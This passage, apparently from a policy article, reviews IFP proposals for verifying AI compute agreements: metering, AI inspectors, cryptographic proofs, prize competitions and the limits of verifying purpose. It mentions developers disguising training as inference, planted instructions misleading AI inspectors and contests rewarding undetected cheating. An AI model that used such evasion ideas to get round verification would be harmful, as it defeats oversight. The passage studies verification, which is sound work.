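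None of these technologies is mature. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. Nobody knows whether metering would still work if a developer disguised its training as inference, or whether an AI inspector could resist instructions planted to mislead it. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but they take far too much extra computation for large-scale use. Prizes might speed up progress on these proofs. An earlier industry-funded competition paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs of this type, and average gains ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold.

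IFP wants CAISI and industry to form a consortium that would pay for test hardware, run prize competitions and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. In the most ambitious competition, teams would sign mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips, and could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP acknowledges that the competition would not reproduce what a government's best hackers could do.

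Purpose may be impossible to verify even with good technology. IFP thinks, for example, that a rule allowing a certain kind of training only if it aims to make models better aligned may be unverifiable in principle. A reserve that stayed inside the developer would have the same problem. An agent forecasting the effects of a treaty and an agent designing a better training method both run as inference, so an inspector could not tell them apart from power readings. The inspector could read the agents' work, but the developer could argue that a study of its rivals' research plans was strategic analysis in the public interest. A trustee that chose the analysts would not have to settle that argument, because the developer would have no say in how the chips were used.
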